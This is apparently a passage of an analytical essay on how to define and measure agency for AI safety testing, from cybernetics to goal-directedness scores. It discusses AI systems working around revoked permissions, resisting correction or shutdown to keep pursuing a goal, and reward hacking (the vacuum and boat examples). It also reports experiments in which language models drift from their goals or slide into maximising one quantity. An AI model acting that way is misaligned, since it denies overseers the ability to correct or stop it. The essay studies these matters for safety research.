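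They also define a narrower idea, the rational agent, which chooses the action it can expect to do best by some measure of performance, given what it has observed so far. This adds a goal, as do the other textbooks, through preferences, an agenda or rewards. Requiring a goal excludes the wind but not the thermostat, because Poole and Mackworth say the thermostat's designer has built a preference for a pleasant temperature into it, and Franklin and Graesser allow an agenda that somebody else has designed.

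The goal in these definitions is also usually the designer's. Russell and Norvig warn that a rational vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up could clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. They suggest rewarding clean floors instead. This is good advice, but it assumes that the system pursues the measure its designer wrote down. The definition gives testers no way to tell whether a system has learned to pursue something else.

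Other additions would exclude the thermostat, such as Bent's requirement that an agent make multi-step plans, or a requirement that it learn. Franklin and Graesser admitted that their class of agents was too large to be useful as it stood, and proposed adding properties for particular purposes, such as learning or the ability to move between machines. For AI safety, the natural ones to add are long-horizon planning, strategic awareness and generality, but these would then determine what counts as an agent more than the original definition does.

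The loop is still useful in a safety test because it directs attention to things that people can inspect and change. For example, a company might run two copies of one model in different harnesses, each of which runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. One copy can look up a customer's order and issue a refund of up to £50, and it loses its notes when the conversation ends. The other can run any command on the company's servers, keeps its notes for months and can start further copies of itself. Both are agents by the definition, but the company can list the differences in an afternoon and remove any of them without retraining the model.

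## Agents as systems that restore their state, tested on Ashby's homeostat and a bacterium

Under the fourth definition, an agent is a system that returns to a certain state, or to a course towards it, after a perturbation (a disturbance from outside). This adds a target state to the loop of observation and action, which can run without one. The definition matters for AI safety because correcting an AI or switching it off is also a disturbance, and people want to know whether the system will undo it.

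### Purpose as the correction of error

The idea took shape during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal. A short paper that the two men wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth helped give rise to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

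In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition. A clock doesn't qualify because its hands aren't heading for any final position, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. A gun doesn't either, since its owner can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does qualify, because signals from the ship keep changing its course. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the system does next.

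Feedback can also increase errors. If a torpedo turns too sharply towards the ship, it overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

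They also ranked feedback systems by how much they predict. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which takes one prediction, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. This ranking is more useful for AI safety than the basic definition because it bears on planning. The torpedo corrects its errors very well, but it predicts at most a ship's path and has no model of the crew.

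### How the homeostat rewired itself

The torpedo's designers decide in advance how it will respond to an error, but animals often have to learn how to respond for themselves. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a comfortable distance. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asks what kind of machine could improve its own behaviour like this. He answers that a machine assembled largely at random, with many parts that jump between fixed settings, tends to rearrange itself until it is stable in its surroundings.

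Ashby's homeostat was a working example. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The position of each magnet controlled an electric current to the other units, so a movement in one unit pushed on all the rest. The machine worked like this:

1. Somebody disturbs the machine, for example by pushing one magnet aside.
2. The change in current moves the other magnets, and their movements act back on the first.
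3. If the connections happen to dampen these movements, all four magnets return to the centre and nothing else happens.
4. If the connections amplify the movements, at least one magnet swings past a set limit.
5. Crossing the limit triggers a switch in that unit, which steps to the next of its 25 positions. Each position gives the unit a different set of connections, which Ashby had chosen at random.
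6. If the magnet is still outside its limits a few seconds later, the switch steps again. Once every magnet stays within its limits, the switches stop and the machine keeps the connections it has.

The homeostat's four switches, with 25 positions each, allow 390,625 combinations of settings. When Ashby reversed a connection, so that a push that used to correct an error now increased it, the machine would step through new settings until it reached a stable one. He called this ultrastability. Unlike the thermostat, which had only one rule, the homeostat has one feedback loop that moves the magnets and a second, slower one that changes how the first works.

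However, the second loop searches blindly. Suppose a larger machine has 40 switches, each with an even chance of landing on a good setting, and is stable only when all 40 are right at once. It would need about 2⁴⁰ attempts on average, or about 35,000 years at one attempt per second. If each switch could keep a good setting while the others went on searching, about seven attempts would normally be enough. Ashby knew that the simple principle was inadequate for large systems, and devoted much of his book to machines whose parts can stay constant for a while and so adapt separately.

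The homeostat satisfies the fourth definition about as well as any machine could, since it even replaces its own means of recovery. It also resists interference in a narrow sense, because if a person pushes a magnet aside, the machine pushes it back. But it has no model of that person, makes no plans, and can change only its own magnets and switches, so it is a clear false positive. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep.

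### What a bacterium has that the homeostat lacks

Nothing happens to the homeostat if a magnet stays outside its limits. Ashby chose those limits, and the machine would be just as intact with different ones. For these reasons, some biologists and philosophers don't consider it an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency that exclude it. Abel and colleagues later used these conditions to argue that agency depends on a frame of reference.

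The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it chemically compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few moments earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it gradually moves towards the sugar without any map of where the sugar is.

- The first condition is individuality, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes it. The homeostat ends wherever its builder put the casing.
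- Asymmetry of interaction means that the system regulates its own dealings with its surroundings. Water pushes the bacterium around, but the bacterium also changes how often it tumbles. A grain of dust that drifts into the sugar has only been carried there.
- Normativity means that the system can do well or badly by a standard that comes from its own organisation. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will starve, and then the processes that made it swim will stop. A stone can't roll downhill badly.

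These conditions solve part of the boundary problem, since the bacterium sets its own boundary regardless of where a tester would like to put it. They also exclude the thermostat. But they don't bring the definition much closer to capturing the danger that comes from planning. A bacterium compares present conditions with those of the last few seconds, and it has no information about doctors or antibiotics. Bacteria kill large numbers of people by multiplying, without predicting what their victims will do.

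The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is an attempt to describe everything that keeps itself going in one mathematical theory. According to the summary in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026), an organism has to stay within a narrow range of acceptable states, and any departure counts as "surprise". Surprise is the negative logarithm of a state's probability. For a bacterium that spends half its life in lukewarm water and a thousandth of it in dangerously hot water, being in the lukewarm water carries 1 bit of surprise and being in the hot water about 10 bits. An organism can't normally calculate its surprise directly, so in the theory it reduces free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and depends only on the organism's observations and its model of the world. It can do this by improving the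 model or by acting, such as by swimming somewhere cooler.

The main criticism is that the theory is a description mistaken for a mechanism. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, warn that a system that behaves as though it were making inferences may contain nothing but ordinary physical processes. They also report doubts about the theory's statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings, which fits poorly where material keeps flowing across it. The first criticism matters more for safety because, if the mathematics fits a bacterium and a strategist equally well, a tester learns very little by showing that it fits a new AI system.

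### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint criticizes the division into agent and environment, and his own definition doesn't need it. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

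One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. The program measures how far the square of its guess is from 2 and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error. With a certain step size, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, approaching 1.414. If somebody changes the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, the next ones are 1.354, 1.399 and 1.411. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change, but this one recovers. If somebody changes the guess to 10, however, the next one is −186 and the numbers then grow without limit, because 10 lies outside the basin.

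Flint applies the same idea to a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a drawing of a house. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. Flint treats the whole chamber as the optimizing system. He doesn't ask which part does the optimizing, and he thinks the question often has no answer. For example, a tree grows to its full height even after losing branches, but we can't divide it into one part that grows and another that causes the growth.

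He then compares optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into something that optimizes and something that is optimized, such as a robot and the vase it carries. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it take the vase to another room, but no tiny change would make a ball roll to a different valley.

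Robustness and retargetability may conflict. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines both exactly for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern is robust if it reaches its target in every setting from a given collection, but some of those settings may include something that changes the target. For example, a pattern that works as a computer calculates whatever its input specifies, so a stray collision that alters the input also alters the result. People want an AI to be robust to accidents but easy for the right people, and only them, to retarget. Nobody could correct a system that was as robust as possible, because it would recover from every attempt to change its goal.

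### A room with 501 temperatures

We can put a number on how far a system narrows the possibilities. Imagine a room whose thermometer reads from 0.0 to 50.0 °C in steps of a tenth of a degree, which gives 501 possible readings. If the target is any reading from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, 11 readings count. A heating and cooling system that brings the room from any of the 501 to one of the 11 narrows the possibilities by

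log₂(501 ÷ 11) ≈ 5.5 bits,

where each bit halves the number of possibilities. If the heating were too weak to cope with readings below 10 °C, the basin would shrink to 401 readings and the narrowing to about 5.2 bits.

The result depends on how we describe the room. Suppose the control panel also has a counter with 1,000 possible values that resets to zero every minute. Including the counter in the configuration raises the narrowing by almost 10 bits, to about 15.5, although the room is as warm as before. We could require the simplest adequate description, but people may disagree about which description that is.

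The number also doesn't measure how much the outcome matters. A program that rigged a 45-candidate election so that the same candidate always won would narrow the possibilities by about 5.5 bits, as much as the heating does. Safety testers would still have to find out what the possibilities were, how the system chose between them, and whether anybody could stop it.

### Balls, bottle caps and disturbances

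Under Flint's definition, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is placed is an optimizing system, and so is a black hole that swallows the matter around it. Flint accepts both cases, and for this reason doesn't yet regard his definition as a good account of agency. He replies that optimization comes in degrees. A barrier in the bowl stops the ball if it is alone, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lifts it over. *Defining optimization*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, also accepts simple systems like the ball as optimizing systems, and reserves "agents" for a more interesting class.

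This reply is reasonable for a theory of optimization. For AI safety, however, the definition alone can't identify the systems to worry about, because the ball and the robot differ in how many obstacles they can overcome and how they do it. The robot must detect a new obstacle and find a way around it, so we again need the concepts of planning and generality.

The bottle cap causes a different problem. Filan introduced the example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* as an objection to the idea that a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower without it. Without the cap, the water would spill or evaporate, so by this definition the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. This seems wrong, since the cap is only a rigid object that somebody made for the purpose. Filan's second example is a liver. Without it, its owner would die and earn nothing, but it would be odd to say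 the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance.

Flint excludes the cap because it keeps water in but never brings any back. The exclusion doesn't depend on limiting the basin to arrangements with the water already inside. If the basin also includes arrangements with water elsewhere in the room, an ordinary cap still fails because it doesn't draw that water in. A special cap that let molecules in but not out would pass, since all the water would eventually collect in the bottle. About the liver, Flint says that the person and the economy around them form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

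Filan wanted a definition of optimization that people could apply by examining a program's code, because one purpose of such a definition is to avoid running dangerous programs. Flint's definition depends on what a system does when somebody disturbs it, and in most cases the only way to find out is to run it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that met the original requirement. Having to run the system is a serious limitation for testing AI, though testers can reduce the risk by running it first in a closed environment where failure does little harm.

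If a system is disturbed only once, the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. If the disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, it will still reach the target, because every configuration in the basin leads there. If the disturbance pushes it out of the basin, the definition doesn't guarantee that it will reach the target. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* treats disturbances this way, as differences in the starting conditions. But people can also disturb a system repeatedly. Suppose a heater warms a room by 0.5 °C a minute and somebody lets in enough cold air to cool it by 0.6 °C a minute. The room would recover from any one of these draughts, but it never reaches 20 °C while they continue. Reaching the target despite constant opposition is a stronger standard, and it is the relevant one if people are trying to stop an AI while it works.

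Some goals also have no end state. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, because faster is always better. We could replace the set of targets with a ranking of all configurations and ask whether the system keeps moving up it. Flint objects, much as Ngo did about maximising, that any system fits some ranking. His definition therefore works best for goals that a system can complete, though many worrying AI scenarios, such as the paperclip maximiser, involve goals with no end state.

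### Staying intact and staying on course

The fourth definition combines two abilities that differ considerably in how dangerous they are. One is homeostasis, in which a system counteracts disturbances to keep some of its own variables within limits. The other is returning to a course towards a target in the outside world.

| System | What it gets back to after a disturbance | When it is finished |
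|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Its own magnets within their limits | As soon as the magnets settle |
| Bacterium | Its own chemistry in working order | Never for long, since it needs more food |
| Homing torpedo | A course towards a ship | When it hits the ship |
| Builders in a chamber | Progress towards a finished house | When the house matches the drawing |
| Software told to increase profits | Progress towards higher profits | Never |

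Restoring one's own state is usually harmless because it has a natural limit. A person stops sweating once their temperature is back to 37 °C, and a body that kept cooling itself would die. The homeostat has nothing left to correct once its magnets are still. Many computer systems are similar. A data centre may have a program that restarts a web server whenever it crashes. The program also restarts the server if an engineer stops it on purpose, but the engineer can switch off the program first, and the program doesn't move itself to another machine to prevent this.

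A system that returns to its course has more reason to interfere with people, because whatever they are doing may be in its way. The builders have to deal with a missing wall, a late delivery and perhaps a neighbour who objects to the house. The better they are at overcoming obstacles, the less it matters to them which obstacle they meet. An AI system that is good at working around crashed servers and missing files may, for the same reason, be good at working around a person who has changed their mind. This property, persistent goal pursuit even under correction, is relevant to risk.

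An accident and a correction can look almost identical to a system. If a coding agent loses access to a server because a cable has failed, it would be helpful for the agent to look for another route. If it loses access because the programmer has revoked its permission, it should stop, even though the error message may be the same. Under Flint's definition, both are perturbations, and overcoming either counts toward agency. To be useful in safety testing, the definition would have to distinguish disturbances that a system should overcome from those it should accept, which depends on who caused them and with what authority.

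There are exceptions on both sides. A thermostat returns something outside itself, the room, to a target, but it is harmless because it has only one method and a modest target. A system that keeps itself intact is dangerous if doing so requires a growing share of the world's resources, or if the state it restores is "running". A system with a distant goal also has a reason to stay intact, because it can't finish the work if somebody switches it off. Carlsmith's argument about power depends on this kind of reasoning. Such a system preserves itself to serve the outside goal, so a tester who found no built-in drive to survive could not conclude that it would let people shut it down.

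### Language models under pressure

Experiments have tested each ability separately in language models. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, which they define as the tendency to move away from the original goal over time. They gave each model a goal in its opening instructions, then placed it in a simulated stock market where it faced pressure to pursue competing goals.

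Every model tested drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text as that text got longer. A model that has just made thirty trades of one kind may make another just to continue the pattern, though the correlation doesn't prove that this caused the drift.

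By the fourth definition, the model that drifted least was the most agent-like. Its steadiness was good in this experiment because the researchers had chosen the goal, but it would be bad if the goal were a mistake and somebody wanted to change it. The experiment measured how well a model resists distraction, and a model could easily do that well without resisting correction, or the reverse.

Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to homeostasis in *BioBlue*. They gave language models four kinds of simple task over many turns, with the current state described in text. In the first, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. If the ideal amount of food were 20 units, for example, 30 would be as much of a failure as 10. In the second, the model had to keep several quantities near their targets. The third required it to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it,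 and the fourth required it to balance two goals that each had diminishing returns.

The models often did well at first, so they seemed to understand the tasks. Some runs went well to the end, but in others the models began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the rest, and they usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that confusion alone doesn't explain these errors, because it should produce errors in all directions, whereas these repeatedly looked like maximizing a single quantity.

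This result is worrying because a common proposal for safer AI is to give it limited goals, such as getting enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. The experiment suggests that stating a limited goal in the instructions doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. But the tasks were simple number games, and a model that kept repeating its last few moves would also appear to maximize something. Testers could check this by changing which action the model had been repeating just before the slide. Both experiments used models from 2024, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, though the tests would be easy to repeat.

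A model that starts maximizing fails to return to its assigned state, so under a strict reading of the definition it is less of an agent than one that stays in balance. For safety, the ranking should be reversed if the model has wide influence, because a system that has stopped correcting itself and keeps acquiring more of one thing has lost the limit that made homeostasis reassuring.

### Reserving agency for living things

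A stricter definition requires an agent to produce itself as well as restore its own state. Gardner and Baulin divide systems into three groups on roughly this basis. "Agential" systems are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves, which so far only living organisms do. "Agentic" systems, such as those built on language models, give an impression of autonomy. Non-agentic systems are tools that don't give that impression. Gardner and Baulin call much of what companies sell as agentic AI a facade, and think that words like "belief" and "planning" distract researchers from the mathematics that the systems carry out.

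The distinction between organisms and machines is real. A language model doesn't repair its own hardware, and if the company that runs it goes bankrupt, it does nothing to stay in existence unless somebody has given it a task that requires this. But a safety rule that applied only to agential systems would cover every bacterium and no AI. It would miss a language model with saved notes, full access to a company's servers and accurate information about who can switch it off, because the model produces no part of itself, even though it has most of the risk-relevant properties. That is a much worse false negative than the boat that circled in its lagoon. Gardner and Baulin don't propose their categories as a test of danger, though, and are mainly asking which ideas will lead to better AI.

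*Modelling the Threat from AI* starts from nearly the same biology but reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. It also holds that only living things have agency so far, so it identifies the danger as machines that acquire it, such as its self-reproducing, energy-seeking digital organism. The article describes a crude robot from 1998 that used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and argues that such a machine could spread like an invasive species if it could make its own replacements. It recommends engineering standards to stop machines from seeking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of computer networks to detect any that have begun to.

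Such a machine could do enormous damage if it spread faster than people could remove it, but the article is less convincing about where to look for this danger. It distinguishes bacteria from viruses by their ability to process energy, yet one of its own examples of widespread harm without intelligence is smallpox, a virus that killed vast numbers of people by using the energy and machinery of their cells. A digital system could similarly copy itself onto other people's servers and use their electricity. Because it would never have to find energy for itself, a ban on energy-seeking machines wouldn't apply to it, and an audit might show only that some computers were busy.

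## Measures of goal-directedness, tested on a small decision problem

Several researchers define agency through the link between behaviour and outcomes. They measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a particular outcome explains or predicts what a system does. This is meant to show which outcome a program is directed towards, which can't be determined from the energy its computer uses.

A small decision problem makes the proposed measures easy to compare. A mouse faces two glass doors, and a coin toss decides which one has cheese behind it. The mouse can see the cheese before it chooses.

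### Treating something as if it had a goal

Instrumentalists about belief and desire rely on what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which he contrasts with the physical stance. With the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and how it is built. With the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone who protects their queen because they expect a chess engine to try to capture it is taking the intentional stance. They could in principle predict the engine's move from its code, but not in the time allowed for a move.

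In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's cases that show when each stance is more useful. Physics describes a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows that particular curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20°C" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple descriptions. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves reacts to the board without searching ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" predicts a good deal and is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would be an enormous list of numbers.

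Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers the view that software can't have goals and that the goal always belongs to its user. He thinks this is right for calculators and compilers, but notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its owner asks what the agent was trying to do.

The stance has a weakness that matters for safety, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the mouse always picks the door without the cheese. It may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese but believe, from an earlier experiment, that each door leads to the opposite room. Levine's example is a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly labels a motorway as the customer's address. An engineer who attributed the error to the drone's goal would not correct the map.

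### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" is a goal and a planner that usually picks the best action for that goal. The two kinds start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards whichever kind predicted the behaviour better.

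We can do this by hand for the mouse. Suppose a device is a table that lists a door for each position of the cheese. There are four such tables: always left, always right, towards the cheese and away from it. Suppose also that the only possible goals are to get the cheese and to avoid it. The mouse then finds the cheese every time, on both sides. One table in four predicted this, and so did one goal in two, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is

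½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔.

A thousand more trials wouldn't change the result, because the remaining table and the remaining goal make the same predictions. The two-door problem is too small to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that goes to it by reflex.

Orseau and colleagues therefore used a larger world, a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. Each agent headed for one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

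| What the object did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because its balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would probably not have reached it.

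The results depend on which explanations the researchers allow. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating the object as a device explains this path better if every agent must keep a single goal, but treating it as an agent explains the path far better if agents can occasionally change goals. Similarly, the boat that circled in its lagoon to collect points would look like a device to anyone whose list of goals included only winning the race.

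A very broad list of devices also causes difficulties. If the list includes every possible computer program, it includes one that takes a goal and plans for it. Describing any agent as a device then adds only the length of that planning program to the description, so the distinction between agents and devices becomes much less sharp. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. That is reasonable for a theory of how people see agents, but two testing institutes with different lists of devices could disagree about the same product.

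### Changing what an action does

An experimenter can learn more by interfering. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For the mouse, a test based on this definition would go as follows:

1. The tester writes down what affects what. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's choice, and both affect whether it eats.
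2. The tester writes down the rule behind each effect. The mouse's policy is to enter the door with the cheese behind it, and each door leads to the room behind it.
3. The tester changes the rule for the outcome and leaves everything else alone, for instance by digging tunnels so that each door leads to the opposite room.
4. The mouse gets a chance to discover the change. If it starts to choose the door without the cheese, and so gets the cheese, its policy depended on what its actions achieved. If it keeps walking towards the cheese and going hungry, it had only a reflex.

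This separates the two explanations, which a thousand ordinary trials could not do. It also excludes the thermostat. As Levine points out, a thermostat built to control a heater will chill the room if somebody wires it to an air conditioner instead. Each fall in temperature makes it run the air conditioner more, which cools the room further.

But Ashby's harmless homeostat, which found new settings when he reversed a connection, passes the test. The system that kept collecting shields in a world without monsters fails, which is the right result if we want to know whether it responds to how useful shields are now.

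For AI systems, the test result depends heavily on what counts as a chance to discover the change. If developers may retrain the system, nearly every trained program passes, including a spam filter, because training in the altered world would have produced a different policy. Without retraining, a frozen program that breaks into one kind of network could fail the test and still do great damage. A language model with tools is an intermediate case, because it can pass within a single task even though its weights stay fixed.

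*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a more technical objection to Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents in data. The procedure requires somebody to label certain variables in advance as rules ("mechanisms") and the rest as ordinary events, but the same situation can be written with or without those labels. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

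### What adaptation implies about knowledge

A system can pass the causal test once with little understanding, as the homeostat shows, but it needs more to pass under many different changes. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt: if a system responds nearly as well as possible to a wide enough range of changes in its environment, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from the system's choices.

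Suppose a system chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients with one form of a disease and nobody with the other form. Treatment B cures 60 per cent of patients with the other form and nobody with the first. The system can't tell which form a patient has, but it knows what share of patients have each. The testers raise the share who need B, called α, until the system switches from A to B. The best moment to switch is when the two treatments would cure equally many people:

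0.9 × (1 − α) = 0.6 × α, so α = 0.6.

An observer who saw only the switch at 0.6 could infer that the system treats A as 1.5 times as effective as B. The theorem's proof repeats this inference for one part of the environment after another.

This connects goal-directedness with strategic awareness. If an AI system kept succeeding while testers changed who could revoke its permissions, which messages its supervisors read and how quickly they responded, its choices would imply that it had a fairly accurate model of its supervision. The tests would have to include such changes, because adapting perfectly to new mazes shows only that a system has a model of mazes.

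The theorem applies only when the observer knows the system's goal, the system knows which change is in force, and the system's decisions do not alter the parts of the environment that determine its score. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel deals with goals made up of several steps. The longer the chains of sub-goals a system can handle, the more accurately an observer can reconstruct its model of the world. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the chain's length, so quadrupling the length halves the error. Neither result shows that the system stores this model internally.

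### Bits of evidence for a goal

The causal test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that always finds the cheese from one that finds it fairly often. MacDermott and colleagues define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a stated goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

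To make the prediction, they imagine creatures that pursue the goal with every possible degree of skill. At each degree, they assume the most random behaviour that achieves that much success, so as not to build in anything else about the creature. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single choice among n options, the score is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log₂ π_β(D | S) − log₂(1 ÷ n)

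- S is what the mouse sees, here the position of the cheese.
- D is the door it then chooses.
- β (beta) is the degree of skill. At 0 the imagined creature chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. A negative β describes a creature that tends to pick the worst.
- π_β(D | S) is the probability that a creature with that skill would make the choice the mouse made.

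Suppose the mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. The imagined creature that predicts this mouse best is one that also finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
2. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, which is about −0.72.
3. A coin toss would predict each choice with probability ½, and its average is −1. The difference is about 0.28 bits.

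A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues express the same quantities in natural logarithms, which give 0.19 for the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time and 0.69 for the perfect one.

MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, which is why the drop from 1 to 0.28 seems steep for a mouse that is usually right. With only two doors, a mouse with no interest in cheese would often find it by luck, and each mistake makes luck a better explanation of the mouse's successes.

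### What the score depends on

The same mouse can get very different scores if we supply a different goal. In the table below, the goal in the last column is to end up in the left-hand room, whatever it contains.

| The mouse's behaviour | Score for getting the cheese | Score for reaching the left-hand room |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0 |
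| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 bit | 0 |

Someone who tested the fourth mouse only for an interest in cheese would conclude that it had no goal. MEG does not distinguish between causing an outcome and preventing it, because neither is likely to be an accident. The fifth mouse therefore scores as high as the first. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance, and a safety test would need this change. Without it, a coding agent that never locked an administrator out of a server would get the maximum score for locking administrators out.

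The score also depends on the number of options. With four doors, a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 2 bits, and one that finds it 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.96, nearly as high as a perfect mouse with two doors. Scores also add up over several choices, so an 80 per cent mouse that makes ten separate two-door choices scores 2.8 bits. The scores of two AI systems are therefore comparable only if both systems faced the same task.

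The score doesn't depend on reach, except that a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect at all. If we replace the mouse with a program that sends a bank's money to one of two accounts and always picks the account its owner prefers, the program also scores 1 bit.

If nobody knows which goal to supply, a computer can search many possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where a simulated agent has to reach a goal while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to three, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 when they added a fourth square. The score for the best goal the search found stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent was still heading reliably for the nearest goal squares, so a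 narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better. Safety researchers most want to detect systems whose behaviour fits some goal other than the one people wrote down, and this is a small, harmless example.

They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Testers therefore don't have to wait years for evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, though a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that it has a goal for next week.

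### What counts as wanting cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such number can be an objective measurement. In their view, a score reflects how well a particular formal model fits a system, and different observers can reasonably choose different models.

One of their weaker examples has no cheese, so walking at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, but MEG gives every behaviour zero in this case, which is sensible when there is no evidence either way.

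The problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. If the cheese is always yellow and nothing else is, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" both score 1 bit. A tester could separate these two goals by putting white cheese behind one door and yellow soap behind the other, but that would not separate "get cheese" from "get white food". More experiments can rule out more goals, but an unlimited number will still fit what the testers have seen.

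Adding a second mouse causes a different problem for MEG, which treats the rest of the world as a fixed set of probabilities. Suppose both mice want the cheese and can watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what each expects the other to expect. Methods from game theory can handle several decision-makers, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of options. I consider this their most important objection for AI safety, since an AI system and its overseers may each try to predict the other.

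The best reply is that a measure can be relative to a stated goal and still yield testable predictions. If the mouse has found the cheese in 80 of 100 trials, we should expect it to do so in about 80 of the next 100, and anyone who uses the same doors and the same definition of cheese can check. The same reply applies to Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on a frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this reply. They want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold, but they don't think the measures are misguided.

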